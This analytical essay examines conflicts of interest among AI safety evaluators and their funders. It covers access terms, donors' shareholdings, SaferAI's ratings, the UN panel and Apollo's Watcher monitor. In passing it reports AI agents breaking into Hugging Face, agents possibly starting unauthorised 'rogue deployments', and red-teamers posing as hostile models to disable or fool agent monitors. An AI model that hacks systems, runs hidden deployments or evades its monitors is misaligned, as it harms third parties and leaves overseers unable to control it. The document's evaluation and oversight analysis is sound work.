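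METR negotiated the terms in advance, with help from a law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version but had no editorial control over the rest. A company could also withdraw without public notice.

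Silent withdrawal is the weakest of these terms, because it can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose six companies take part, METR privately finds serious problems at two of them, and those two leave. The public report would describe the four safer companies, and readers would not know that the other two had taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2026, but readers can't rule it out when companies are allowed to withdraw silently. If METR had to name any company that left, companies would have a reason to stay, but perhaps fewer would have agreed to join.

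METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise, but its findings do not read like those of an evaluator that had been bought. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, and that more robust ones would become much more plausible within months. The effect of dependence is easier to see in the rules of the exercise, which the companies had to accept before METR could investigate.

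### The review after the Hugging Face break-in

The review of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face is the best-documented case of evaluators depending on a company for access, mainly because the reviewers described that dependence themselves. The reviewers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which is funded by philanthropy. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for the analysis and restricted the dates it could cover.

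OpenAI paid no fee, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits for its models in six days. METR's policy allowed the credits but would have ruled out a cash payment of that size. The distinction is defensible, because credits can't pay a salary and are no use once the project ends. The amount is also small compared with the $71 million that METR had recently raised. But the reviewers could not have read so much material without the credits, and OpenAI controlled how fast they could work by limiting their tokens per minute. At their request, it raised the limit from 40 million on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

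OpenAI's control of the data mattered more. For their first two visits, the reviewers worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the set was, they randomly sampled messages that agents had sent each other. Fifteen of these concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could find the sender of only three among the transcripts. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. After the reviewers reported the gap, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. They estimated that the agents in the final collection had sent well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

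OpenAI deserves credit for this, and the reviewers thanked it. But if OpenAI had held to the original plan of two days on site, the reviewers would have had to publish an account that left out most of the agents that sent messages about the attack, or publish nothing. Their sampling method is worth copying because it let them measure how much they were missing without seeing it.

The reviewers also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign otherwise, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material, even though copies of it had taken part in the incident, and they warned that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

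The two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI added one of them, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. A finding that the test was partly to blame would suit OpenAI, though the question was sensible. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* points out that the other six follow a list METR had published the day before. The agreement left out some of the most important items on that list, including how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI covered the whole episode in its own report, which the reviewers neither saw in advance nor checked.

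OpenAI had considerable control over publication. The reviewers were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The reviewers quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report to the company, and OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim quotations in the public one. The reviewers also changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after comments from OpenAI. They state in the public report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. This gives readers some protection because they can learn whether the cuts mattered without seeing what was cut, but it depends on the reviewers being willing to disclose important cuts.

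A footnote explains why they might hesitate. METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and the reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. Wijk and colleagues write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their substantive claims. This is unusually direct evidence that dependence on access influences what evaluators publish, because the reviewers reported it themselves. Critics usually have to infer this from patterns across many studies. By the reviewers' account, the influence affected how they presented their findings but didn't change the findings themselves. Someone who could read both the private and public versions could check this.

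A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI rather than the reviewers, complaining that the company had imposed "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader drew a comparison with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. Cotra also argued, according to MINT Research, that this kind of access should not be left to a company's discretion. In August 2026 the alternative was probably no outside review at all, which was a good reason to accept the terms but also allowed OpenAI to set them.

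### The Youth AI Safety Institute

The Youth AI Safety Institute depends on the AI industry for money. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to PulseAugur's *AI Safety Institute Faces Conflict of Interest Concerns*. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspector" in May 2026.

The joke describes the conflict accurately, but it isn't evidence that the institute has softened a finding. Having two funders helps a little, because neither can close the institute by withdrawing its money. But Anthropic and OpenAI both sell chatbots, so a finding against chatbots in general could displease both. If a finding exposed a weakness in only one company's product, the other might even welcome it.

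METR's rules would forbid the Anthropic money. Apollo's would forbid a general grant from Anthropic if the institute evaluated Anthropic's products, but would allow a fee for each evaluation. Both policies rule out general grants from a company under assessment, though they differ on much else. A fee pays for a defined piece of work, so outsiders can check whether the evaluator delivered it. It is harder to tell what a company expects in return for a grant.

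The seriousness of the conflict depends on what share of the budget each funder provides, how long the commitments last, and whether either funder has a say in appointments or publication. The institute would be much freer with ten years of funding paid in advance than with the same total paid in annual grants.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to having outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic also has an arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm. The commitments promise much deeper access, but there is a dispute over publishing the evaluators' findings.

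Embedding had already produced useful results. In March 2026 a METR researcher finished three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting as a hostile AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR cautioned that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning. In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses. An outsider who could only send questions to a finished model would have had little chance of discovering any of this.

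An embedded evaluator depends more closely on the company, needing its accounts, equipment and goodwill every day, and gets to know the people whose work is under review. Publication is also harder. Someone who tests a public chatbot can publish nearly everything, because anyone could repeat the test, so a clause that lets the company remove non-public information is harmless. The same clause could cover an embedded evaluator's entire report, because almost everything the evaluator learns is non-public.

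Developers have fair reasons to want some control over what evaluators publish. A detailed account of how to defeat a monitoring system would help attackers, and rivals would like to know how a model was trained. But a company can protect those details without controlling the evaluator's conclusions. For example, the terms of a review could let the company remove technical details but not block the conclusions, set a fixed deadline for its objections, and require the evaluator to say publicly whether the cuts mattered. The Hugging Face review included such a public statement. Without terms like these, a developer could announce that outsiders had examined its systems and let the public assume that they approved.

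A consulting firm and a small nonprofit would both have something to lose in a dispute with a developer over publication, but for different reasons. A firm the size of Accenture has many other clients and could survive one developer's displeasure. But if it also earns money by helping businesses use that developer's models, a damaging finding could hurt its own sales. METR, a nonprofit, doesn't have that problem, but losing a major developer's cooperation would hurt it much more.

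### What each policy leaves in place

METR's policy almost completely removes its dependence on developers' fees and grants, but METR still depends on its donors and on access, including free use of models. Apollo's policy rules out grants, investments and contingent payment, and keeps staff with a financial interest out of the evaluation. Apollo still depends on repeat fees and access, and it has a further commercial interest because it sells monitoring products.

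An evaluator's conflict policy cannot end its dependence on the developer for access, because the developer owns what the evaluator needs. An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but then it learns nothing, and a less strict evaluator may take its place. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, neither of which METR could do in the Hugging Face case.

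Technology can reduce a developer's control over an evaluation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial by Google DeepMind and AVERI, an auditing organisation led by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. The trial allowed AVERI to test a model without letting Google see the test questions, so Google could not use them to prepare the model or work out what AVERI suspected. Google still had to agree to the trial and supply the model.

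## Donors and investors who own shares in AI companies

An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still depend on a developer through its donors. If a foundation owns shares in an AI company, the amount it can give depends partly on the company's value. A finding that lowers that value therefore also reduces the money that might pay for the evaluator's next investigation. This can happen even if the evaluator owns no shares and doesn't know what its donor owns.

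### From share price to grant

A foundation with $10 billion that gives away 5 per cent of its wealth each year makes $500 million in annual grants. If it holds a fifth of its wealth, $2 billion, in AI shares and those shares halve in value, it has $9 billion left and its annual grants fall to $450 million. Its grantees would notice the loss, but most would survive it. The outcome would be much worse if the foundation held more of its wealth in AI.

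| Share of wealth in AI | Wealth after the shares halve | Annual grants | Fall in grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $9 billion | $450 million | 10% |
| 50% | $7.5 billion | $375 million | 25% |
| 90% | $5.5 billion | $275 million | 45% |

It also matters whether the shares are all in one company, because an evaluator usually reports on one company at a time. Suppose a critical report lowers a developer's share price by 5 per cent. A foundation with $9 billion in that developer loses $450 million, and its grants fall by $22.5 million a year. A foundation that has spread $2 billion evenly over ten AI companies loses $10 million, and its grants fall by $500,000 a year.

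Foundations often smooth their spending over several years, so actual grants would change more slowly than this. The possible gains are also larger than the losses. If the shares tripled instead of halving, the foundation with 90 per cent of its wealth in AI would have $28 billion and could give away $1.4 billion a year.

A donor who plans to give away the proceeds from their shares has as much reason to care about the shares' value as one who would spend the money on themselves, because a higher value means more money for causes such as vaccines or safety research. A donor who owns shares in only one developer also has reason to welcome harsh findings about its rivals and to favour research that makes its products easier to sell.

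### What the main donors own

Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures. People in the field have long noted that Good Ventures has investments in leading AI companies. Its exposure to AI also depends on how much of the couple's Facebook fortune is still in shares of Meta, which owns Facebook and now develops AI models.

Coefficient is relying more on outside donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than the couple. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, put the total for that year at over $1 billion in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so the other donors provided roughly a fifth. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for new AI wealth,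 along with the OpenAI Foundation. Berger replied that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". That may well be true today, but Coefficient's budget will depend more on Anthropic's share price if it comes to rely more on Anthropic's shareholders.

Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. The article reports no evidence that Karnofsky's job has influenced Coefficient's grants. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's entry on *Coefficient Giving* lists him as a board member. Wikipedia is weak evidence for this, but if the entry is right, an Anthropic employee helps oversee the largest funder of research on Anthropic's risks.

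Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, most directly combines the roles of investor and donor. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and attends its board meetings as an observer. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019, according to the same paper.

Anthropic's own staff may soon matter more than either. In January 2026 its seven co-founders pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the pledge could reach $37.8 billion, based on reported stakes and Anthropic's valuation at the time. Other employees have pledged shares too, and one employee says that Anthropic matches their gifts. By this account, relatively early staff get a three-to-one match on up to half their equity, and later staff get a one-to-one match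 on up to a quarter.

The article is a secondary source, and some of its figures are wrong. It gives Coefficient's total giving since 2011, across all causes, as about $336 million, which is less than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025 alone. Smith gives the total as $7 billion. The article is more believable on who holds which job than on amounts of money, so the figures for Tallinn's stake and the founders' pledge are rough.

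### The projection of $40 billion a year

In September 2026 Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, rounded from the $37 billion implied by Ransohoff's estimate. Berger compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all US giving. The projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market.

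Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has not listed, and an analyst cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why OpenAI's IPO Is Likely Slipping Into 2027* (2026) thinks it should wait until 2027.

Even Anthropic's half of the money will arrive slowly. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell only 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. The founders' pledge does not specify recipients. The underlying estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets dates from May, six months before the market set a price for Anthropic, so it could be too high or too low.

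When donors pledge shares in an AI company, the amount they can give depends on the share price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold shares at $83 and that trading opened at $111.50. A block of pledged shares worth $1 billion at the offer price was worth about $1.34 billion at the open. The price could fall just as quickly after a serious accident or an alarming evaluation. Donors would then have less to spend on safety research just when the public most wanted it.

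### SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, is a good test of whether a shareholder's money makes an evaluator lenient. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder. SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria it adapted from aviation and nuclear safety, and Anthropic consistently comes first. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on the rating method, and SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy, according to the article.

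SaferAI has nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score. The article reports three downgrades, but the three scores it lists show only two, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. SaferAI probably doesn't exist to flatter Anthropic, since it scored the company so low and kept cutting the score after SaferAI's main funder had invested in Anthropic.

The downgrades don't rule out leniency, because a lenient evaluator can also lower a score. If a rater with no ties to Anthropic would have cut its score to 1.3, then 1.7 would be generous. Anthropic's investors can also gain from its rank, even when every company gets a poor mark, because a business choosing between chatbots may care only about which company is safest. A cut from 1.9 to 1.7 that leaves Anthropic in first place hurts them much less than a fall to third.

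Anthropic's first place isn't evidence of bias either, since some company has to rank first and Anthropic may manage risk better than its competitors. The choice and weighting of the 65 criteria deserve more suspicion than any single score, because an adviser from a rated company could most improve or distort the ratings there without anyone acting improperly. An engineer from Anthropic knows which safety measures are practical, but is also likely to think of the measures that Anthropic already takes.

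SaferAI publishes its method, so outsiders could check much of this. They could apply the same criteria to documents with the companies' names removed, test whether Anthropic still comes first under other reasonable weightings, or compare the results with those of a rater whose donors own no AI shares. Until someone runs such checks, SaferAI's ratings are reasonable evidence from an evaluator with a serious conflict of interest. SaferAI could reduce that conflict with little effort by publishing a conflict-of-interest policy and giving employees of rated companies no role in the method.

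### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to report annually on the opportunities and risks of AI. The members, appointed in February 2026, elected Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The resolution (United Nations, 2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so if appointed. That clause does not mention making the disclosures public.

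The panel's preliminary report prompted the first public dispute. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in July that the report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The report also contained no declarations of members' interests. They added that this was "not evidence of capture". Dignum disclosed having served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar grants.

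On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that a UN AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The acknowledgement doesn't mean that the panel's findings are wrong, but it raises questions about which members have ties, how much money is involved and what the UN has done about the conflicts.

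*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that candidates' declarations were assessed before their nomination and that the UN agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal. The United Nations' *FAQ* adds that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, which protects members from interference by officials but not from their own interests. The UN may therefore be managing the conflicts competently in private, but readers of the panel's reports have to take this on trust. On the European Union's equivalent panel, each expert draws up a public declaration of interests, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

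Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so the UN resolution did not outline how the AI panel would settle its rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In the UN's climate panel, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

A tie to a donor who owns shares is usually a weaker conflict of interest than owning the shares oneself. Suppose a panel member runs an institute that gets a third of its budget from a donor who owns shares in Anthropic. The member gains nothing directly when the shares rise, and is one of 40 people who shape the report. But the member may avoid offending the donor, and a co-chair or lead author has more influence than an ordinary member. Judging the UN panel fairly requires these details for each member, which is why Tucker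 and colleagues asked for itemised declarations and a standing committee that could require recusal.

Critics also objected that the report gives more attention to catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI than to the harms of existing systems, an emphasis they said mirrors the research of some prominent members. Donors may have contributed to that emphasis by paying for such research over many years. But scientists tend to think their own subject is important whoever pays for it, so stricter rules on money might not change the report's priorities.

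A tie can arise even when nobody owns shares. For example, Bengio advises the Alignment Project, a British research programme with £27 million from government, industry and philanthropy. The programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, for a project he leads. According to Kahl, a minister told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants, which removes the most obvious problem. The minister did not say what interests the advisers had declared or whether any had recused themselves.

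### How much should the shares worry us?

The main worry is industrial selection, because owning part of a company may lead a donor to favor proposals that assume the company will survive. A group that helps the company test its models could then grow, while a group that wants the government to shut the company down struggles to raise money.

The small number of donors makes this kind of selection more powerful. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a safety group, as saying that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient declined the group's request for $1 million, so the founder is not neutral, and the request may have been weak. But Coefficient has also begun to identify gaps in the field and recruit people to start new organisations, so it increasingly influences which evaluators exist as well as which ones grow.

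Defenders of these donors point out that many of them worried about AI before they had any financial reason to. Berger says Coefficient became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when the subject seemed much stranger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been making grants since 2019, two years before Tallinn led the investment in Anthropic. This history is good evidence that the donors didn't invent their concern to protect their shares, but weaker evidence that their investments don't influence particular grants. A donor's judgement can shift after an investment even if their general beliefs don't. Morganroth, the cardiologist whose methods drug companies liked, also held his views before taking their money.

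The donors also pay for criticism. SaferAI's low scores for Anthropic are the best example, because Tallinn had money at stake. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI is a weaker defence of donors with ties to Anthropic, since OpenAI is Anthropic's rival. To test whether owning shares leads donors to protect a company, critics should look for grants to people who want to restrict that company. Some have proposed checking whether groups that call for binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than other grantees. That would be a useful test, though such groups might also grow slowly because they do worse work or because few donors of any kind agree with them.

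The strongest practical argument for accepting the money is that much of the research would not happen without it. Berger says that Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million by drawing on savings. In November 2025 Coefficient gave it $36 million. Nothing suggests that the drop was a punishment, since large grants often arrive in one year and pay for several. But an organisation with accounts like these cannot easily turn down its main donor. METR can refuse donations from staff at the leading developers because plenty of other people want to fund it.

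Some AI company employees who own shares argue that financial conflicts of interest get too much attention, because living and working among people who share their views distorts their judgement far more. That is plausible, but a large shareholding that biases them in the same direction as their friends and colleagues is an additional reason for concern. These employees also say they never think about the share price when they argue for costly safety measures. This is weak evidence that the shares don't affect their judgement, because people often don't notice what influences them.

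There is good evidence that donors' conflicts of interest are large and could become much larger as Anthropic's staff begin to give, but not that donors' shares have changed the findings of AI safety research. It makes sense to deal with the conflicts now, while the new donors are still deciding how to give.

### Selling shares, giving them away or stepping aside

Recusal is the cheapest remedy and works best in a large organisation. Coefficient could exclude anyone who owns Anthropic shares, or whose spouse works there, from decisions about groups that evaluate Anthropic or its competitors. Recusal works badly when the donor has the conflict, because anyone who chose grants on Tallinn's behalf would know about his Anthropic shares.

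Divestment removes the financial conflict completely, but the donor gives up any future gains. If the imaginary foundation cut its AI holdings from 90 per cent of its wealth to 20, its grants would fall by a tenth rather than nearly half if the shares lost half their value. But if the shares tripled, it could give only $700 million a year instead of $1.4 billion. Some donors might keep AI shares because they expect AI to become more dangerous as it becomes more valuable, and want more money for safety when that happens. They could get much of the same benefit by selling their stake in any company their grantees evaluate and buying shares in many AI companies instead.

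Until recently, many owners could reasonably say, as Barnes could at OpenAI, that they couldn't sell until the company allowed it. Anthropic's shareholders have less of an excuse now that the company is listed, although staff still face limits on how much they can sell and when.

Pledging shares to charity often leaves most of the conflict of interest in place, although it sounds like divestment. If an employee holds $10 million of shares in one company and the price halves, the holding loses $5 million in value, and any shares pledged to charity are worth half as much.

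| What the employee does | Employee's loss | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the shares | $5 million | None |
| Pledges 80% but has not yet given it | $1 million | $4 million |
| Gives 80% to a charitable fund that keeps the shares | $1 million | $4 million |
| Gives 80% to a charitable fund that sells at once | $1 million | None |
| Does the same and sells the other 20% | None | None |

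A pledge greatly reduces the employee's personal loss, which helps if the worry is greed. But people who pledge most of their wealth usually care a great deal about their chosen causes, and the charities' $4 million is still at risk. Moving the shares into a charitable fund doesn't remove that risk until the fund sells them.

A company match can even increase the amount at stake. If an employee with $10 million in shares pledges half to charity and the company adds three times as much in shares of its own, charities can expect $20 million and the employee keeps $5 million. The employee now cares about $25 million that depends on the share price, up from $10 million before the pledge.

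Very rich donors can keep a large financial interest in a company even after giving most of their wealth away. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 per cent of theirs. If that share is worth $37.8 billion, the fifth they keep is worth about $9.5 billion, or an average of $1.35 billion each. The pledge is very generous, but a person with $1.35 billion in a company's shares is not a disinterested judge of whether that company should stop selling its product.

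Safety staff inside the companies could reduce this conflict of interest by taking cash instead of shares. Companies would have to offer cash of similar value, because if pay fell sharply, some good researchers would move to better-paid work on making models more powerful. Some employees see an advantage in keeping their shares, because a colleague who argues for delaying a product is more persuasive when the delay would cost them money too. That may help in internal meetings, but it is little use to outsiders, who mostly hear from shareholders when the company has decided that its product is safe.

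## Researchers who sell the remedy for the risk they study

When research uncovers a danger in AI, shareholders in AI developers usually lose money, while companies that sell protection against that danger usually gain. For example, monitoring tools, which check AI systems in use and flag or block harmful behaviour, sell better when buyers are worried. A researcher who makes such a tool therefore has a financial reason to find more risk. Some people and companies own part of both kinds of business, so which result benefits them depends on how much they would gain or lose on each.

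### Which way the money pulls

Let r be the level of risk that a study reports, A(r) the profit of an AI business and M(r) the profit of a business that sells monitoring tools. The slope A′(r) is the change in the AI business's profit per unit of reported risk when r rises slightly, and M′(r) is the same for the monitoring business. Someone who owns a share a of the AI business and a share m of the monitoring business gains, per unit of extra risk:

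a·A′(r) + m·M′(r)

If the sum is positive, the owner profits from alarming research. If it is negative, the owner profits from reassuring research.

Suppose each additional point of reported risk costs the AI business $10 million, because customers hesitate, and earns the monitoring business $3 million. A company that owns both businesses outright loses $7 million. An investor who owns 2 per cent of the AI business and 30 per cent of the monitoring business loses $0.2 million and gains $0.9 million, for a net gain of $0.7 million. With these numbers, anyone whose percentage of the monitoring business is more than three and a third times their percentage of the AI business gains from a worrying result.

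The percentages can mislead, because the leading AI developers are far larger than the firms that sell safety tools. If a point of risk cost the AI business $1 billion, the same investor would lose $20 million on that business and still gain only $0.9 million on the monitoring business. So a stake in a safety company doesn't by itself show that an investor wants alarming research.

A company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents gains when a study makes people worry about the agents, but it would lose if the study persuaded governments to ban them. A ban would leave the tools with nothing to monitor, ruining that business along with the business of selling agents.

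### Why a seller of both may like a serious risk

The owner of both businesses lost $7 million in the first example because customers reacted as if nothing could reduce the risk. Suppose customers react instead to the risk that remains after they install the monitoring tool. If the tool removes a share f of the original risk r, the remaining risk is r(1 − f). The AI business loses $10 million for each point of remaining risk, and the monitoring business earns $3 million for each point of original risk if its tool works.

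| What the study finds | AI business | Monitoring business | Owner of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 points of risk, and the tool removes 80% | −$4m | +$6m | +$2m |
| 10 points of risk, and the tool removes 80% | −$20m | +$30m | +$10m |
| 10 points of risk, and no tool helps | −$100m | $0 | −$100m |

The owner does best if the study finds a serious risk that the owner's product can manage. With these numbers, the owner gains from each extra point of risk if the product removes more than 70 per cent of it.

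The table gives as much reason to check whether safety companies exaggerate how well their remedies work as whether they exaggerate the danger, which is what critics usually ask about. With 10 points of risk, a claim that the tool removes 80 per cent of it rather than 60 per cent turns the owner's $10 million loss into a $10 million gain.

Large developers may soon be selling remedies for the risks they study. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from selling cyber-defence tools. The companies' warnings about AI hackers may be entirely correct, but they would also help sell the tools.

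### Hobbhahn's case for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that some safety researchers should start companies anyway. Hobbhahn published *The case for AGI safety products* when Apollo left the charity that had sponsored it and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Hobbhahn defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could competently run research projects that would take an expert six months or longer. An AGI safety product makes such systems meaningfully safer and earns a profit. Hobbhahn's examples include automated testing, monitoring of AI agents, and tools for examining a model's inner workings.

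The case depends most on the premise that what customers want is close enough to what prevents catastrophe. Hobbhahn accepts that the two often differ but points to some overlap, such as controls that keep a thief out of a company's files and can also restrain an AI system that has turned against its developer. The premise is most convincing for failures that customers notice. If an AI agent deletes a database, the customer will want a better monitor. But a customer sees nothing wrong when an agent successfully conceals its aims, and so has no reason to pay extra for a tool that would have caught it.

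Hobbhahn also assumes that lessons from today's products will transfer to much more powerful systems, because he thinks AGI will probably be a scaled-up version of current AI. He calls this assumption "load-bearing". By his own account, anyone who thinks safety mainly requires new theory should reject the argument.

A further premise is that safety research will need investors' money. AI systems can increasingly do parts of this research, and Hobbhahn expected that an organisation could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027. He guessed that venture capital would arrive faster than grants. Funding in 2026 makes this premise look weaker, at least for well-known groups. Donors have promised METR and Redwood more than $70 million each, whereas Gray Swan, one of the companies Hobbhahn cites as an example, raised $40 million from investors.

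Finally, Hobbhahn argues that ordinary businesses would build these products too late, because they respond to past failures and a catastrophe has to be prevented before it first happens. He concludes that founders who care about extreme risks should create the market now. It could be large, because companies spend roughly 5 to 10 per cent as much on computer security as on computing.

Hobbhahn concedes two dangers. The first is that a company may be "pulled sideways", away from safety and towards whatever sells. It might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, then find that the developers pay more for tests of ability and for the simulated tasks used to train stronger models. The second is motivated reasoning, since the founders can nearly always tell themselves that a profitable detour will pay for more safety work later. Sometimes that is true, but Hobbhahn admits that it is very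 hard to tell when.

One reader replied that successful start-ups usually change direction at least once, and that a founder should accept a less safety-focused product if it brings in the capital for a better one. This is sensible business advice, but it also means that founders who follow it will routinely be pulled away from their focus on safety.

Both of these dangers concern what a company decides to build. Hobbhahn does not discuss the danger that its researchers will overestimate the risk its product treats. He expects outside companies to have "purer incentives" than AI developers, but a company that sells monitors also has a conflict of interest, in the opposite direction from a developer's. Readers may still benefit from hearing both. If a developer and a monitoring company agree that a certain failure is rare, their agreement is stronger evidence than either one's claim alone.

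### Apollo's research and its product

Apollo is a good test of Hobbhahn's argument because it studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, evaluates developers' systems and sells a monitor. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (February 2026) began by warning that AI agents were "too insecure and unreliable to run unsupervised at scale", then introduced the monitor, Watcher. According to Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, Watcher compares each action of a coding agent (an AI system that writes and changes software) with what the user asked for. It blocks risky actions, explains why, and keeps a record for the customer's security team.

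The warning was also a sales pitch, but that doesn't make it false. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo had reported deceptive behaviour in AI models before it had a monitor to sell, so it did not invent the problem to create a market.

Apollo's tests of other companies' monitors are harder cases. In July 2026 Apollo Research described a pilot in which it attacked auto mode, the system that decides whether Anthropic's coding agent may take its next action. In September it ran a similar pilot on OpenAI's equivalent and said it was working with OpenAI to fix the vulnerabilities it had found. Apollo's own product, Watcher, works with both companies' coding agents, so Apollo was testing products that do much the same job. A customer who reads that the built-in monitor has vulnerabilities may decide to buy another one.

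Apollo also has reasons to be lenient, because it depends on developers for fees and access, and an unfair report could lose it more than a few sales of Watcher would bring in. The published clauses of its conflict policy don't mention Apollo's own products.

The results of such attacks are relatively easy to trust, because the developer can reproduce the vulnerabilities. METR, which sells no monitor, also found weaknesses when its researchers attacked the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo has much more discretion when it judges how often agents misbehave, how serious a lapse is, or what the industry should do about it. For instance, it argues that outsiders should routinely evaluate models during training. That may well be right, but Apollo is one of the few organisations that could sell the service.

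The claims that most need checking are those about Watcher itself. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that the monitor catches 93 per cent of severe failures, with false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of harmless actions. The monitor adds 3 to 5 per cent to the cost of running an agent. According to Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve*, the company tuned the default settings using its research on tens of thousands of records of real coding agents and more than 40 kinds of failure. Combining research with sales helps here, because people who know how agents fail can build a better monitor. But a test that drew on the same kinds of failure would tend to overstate how well the monitor works. An outside group should choose the failures, including some that Apollo has never studied.

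A similar exercise could test whether Apollo's view of the danger is biased. Apollo and a group with nothing to sell could each grade the same records of agents at work, without seeing the other's grades. If Apollo consistently rated the same behaviour as more severe, its commercial interest might explain the difference, but so might its greater experience.

Hobbhahn expected monitoring to be the clearest case of a useful safety product, but wrote that this had "not yet been verified in practice". Watcher's sales pages mostly advertise protection against leaked data, deleted code and broken services, which ordinary businesses care about. Hobbhahn lists selling to such customers as one way a company can be drawn away from safety work, unless the lessons transfer to more dangerous systems. Apollo has kept publishing research on those systems and is moving towards evaluations inside the companies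 that develop them. So far the product does not seem to have replaced the research, though it launched less than a year ago.

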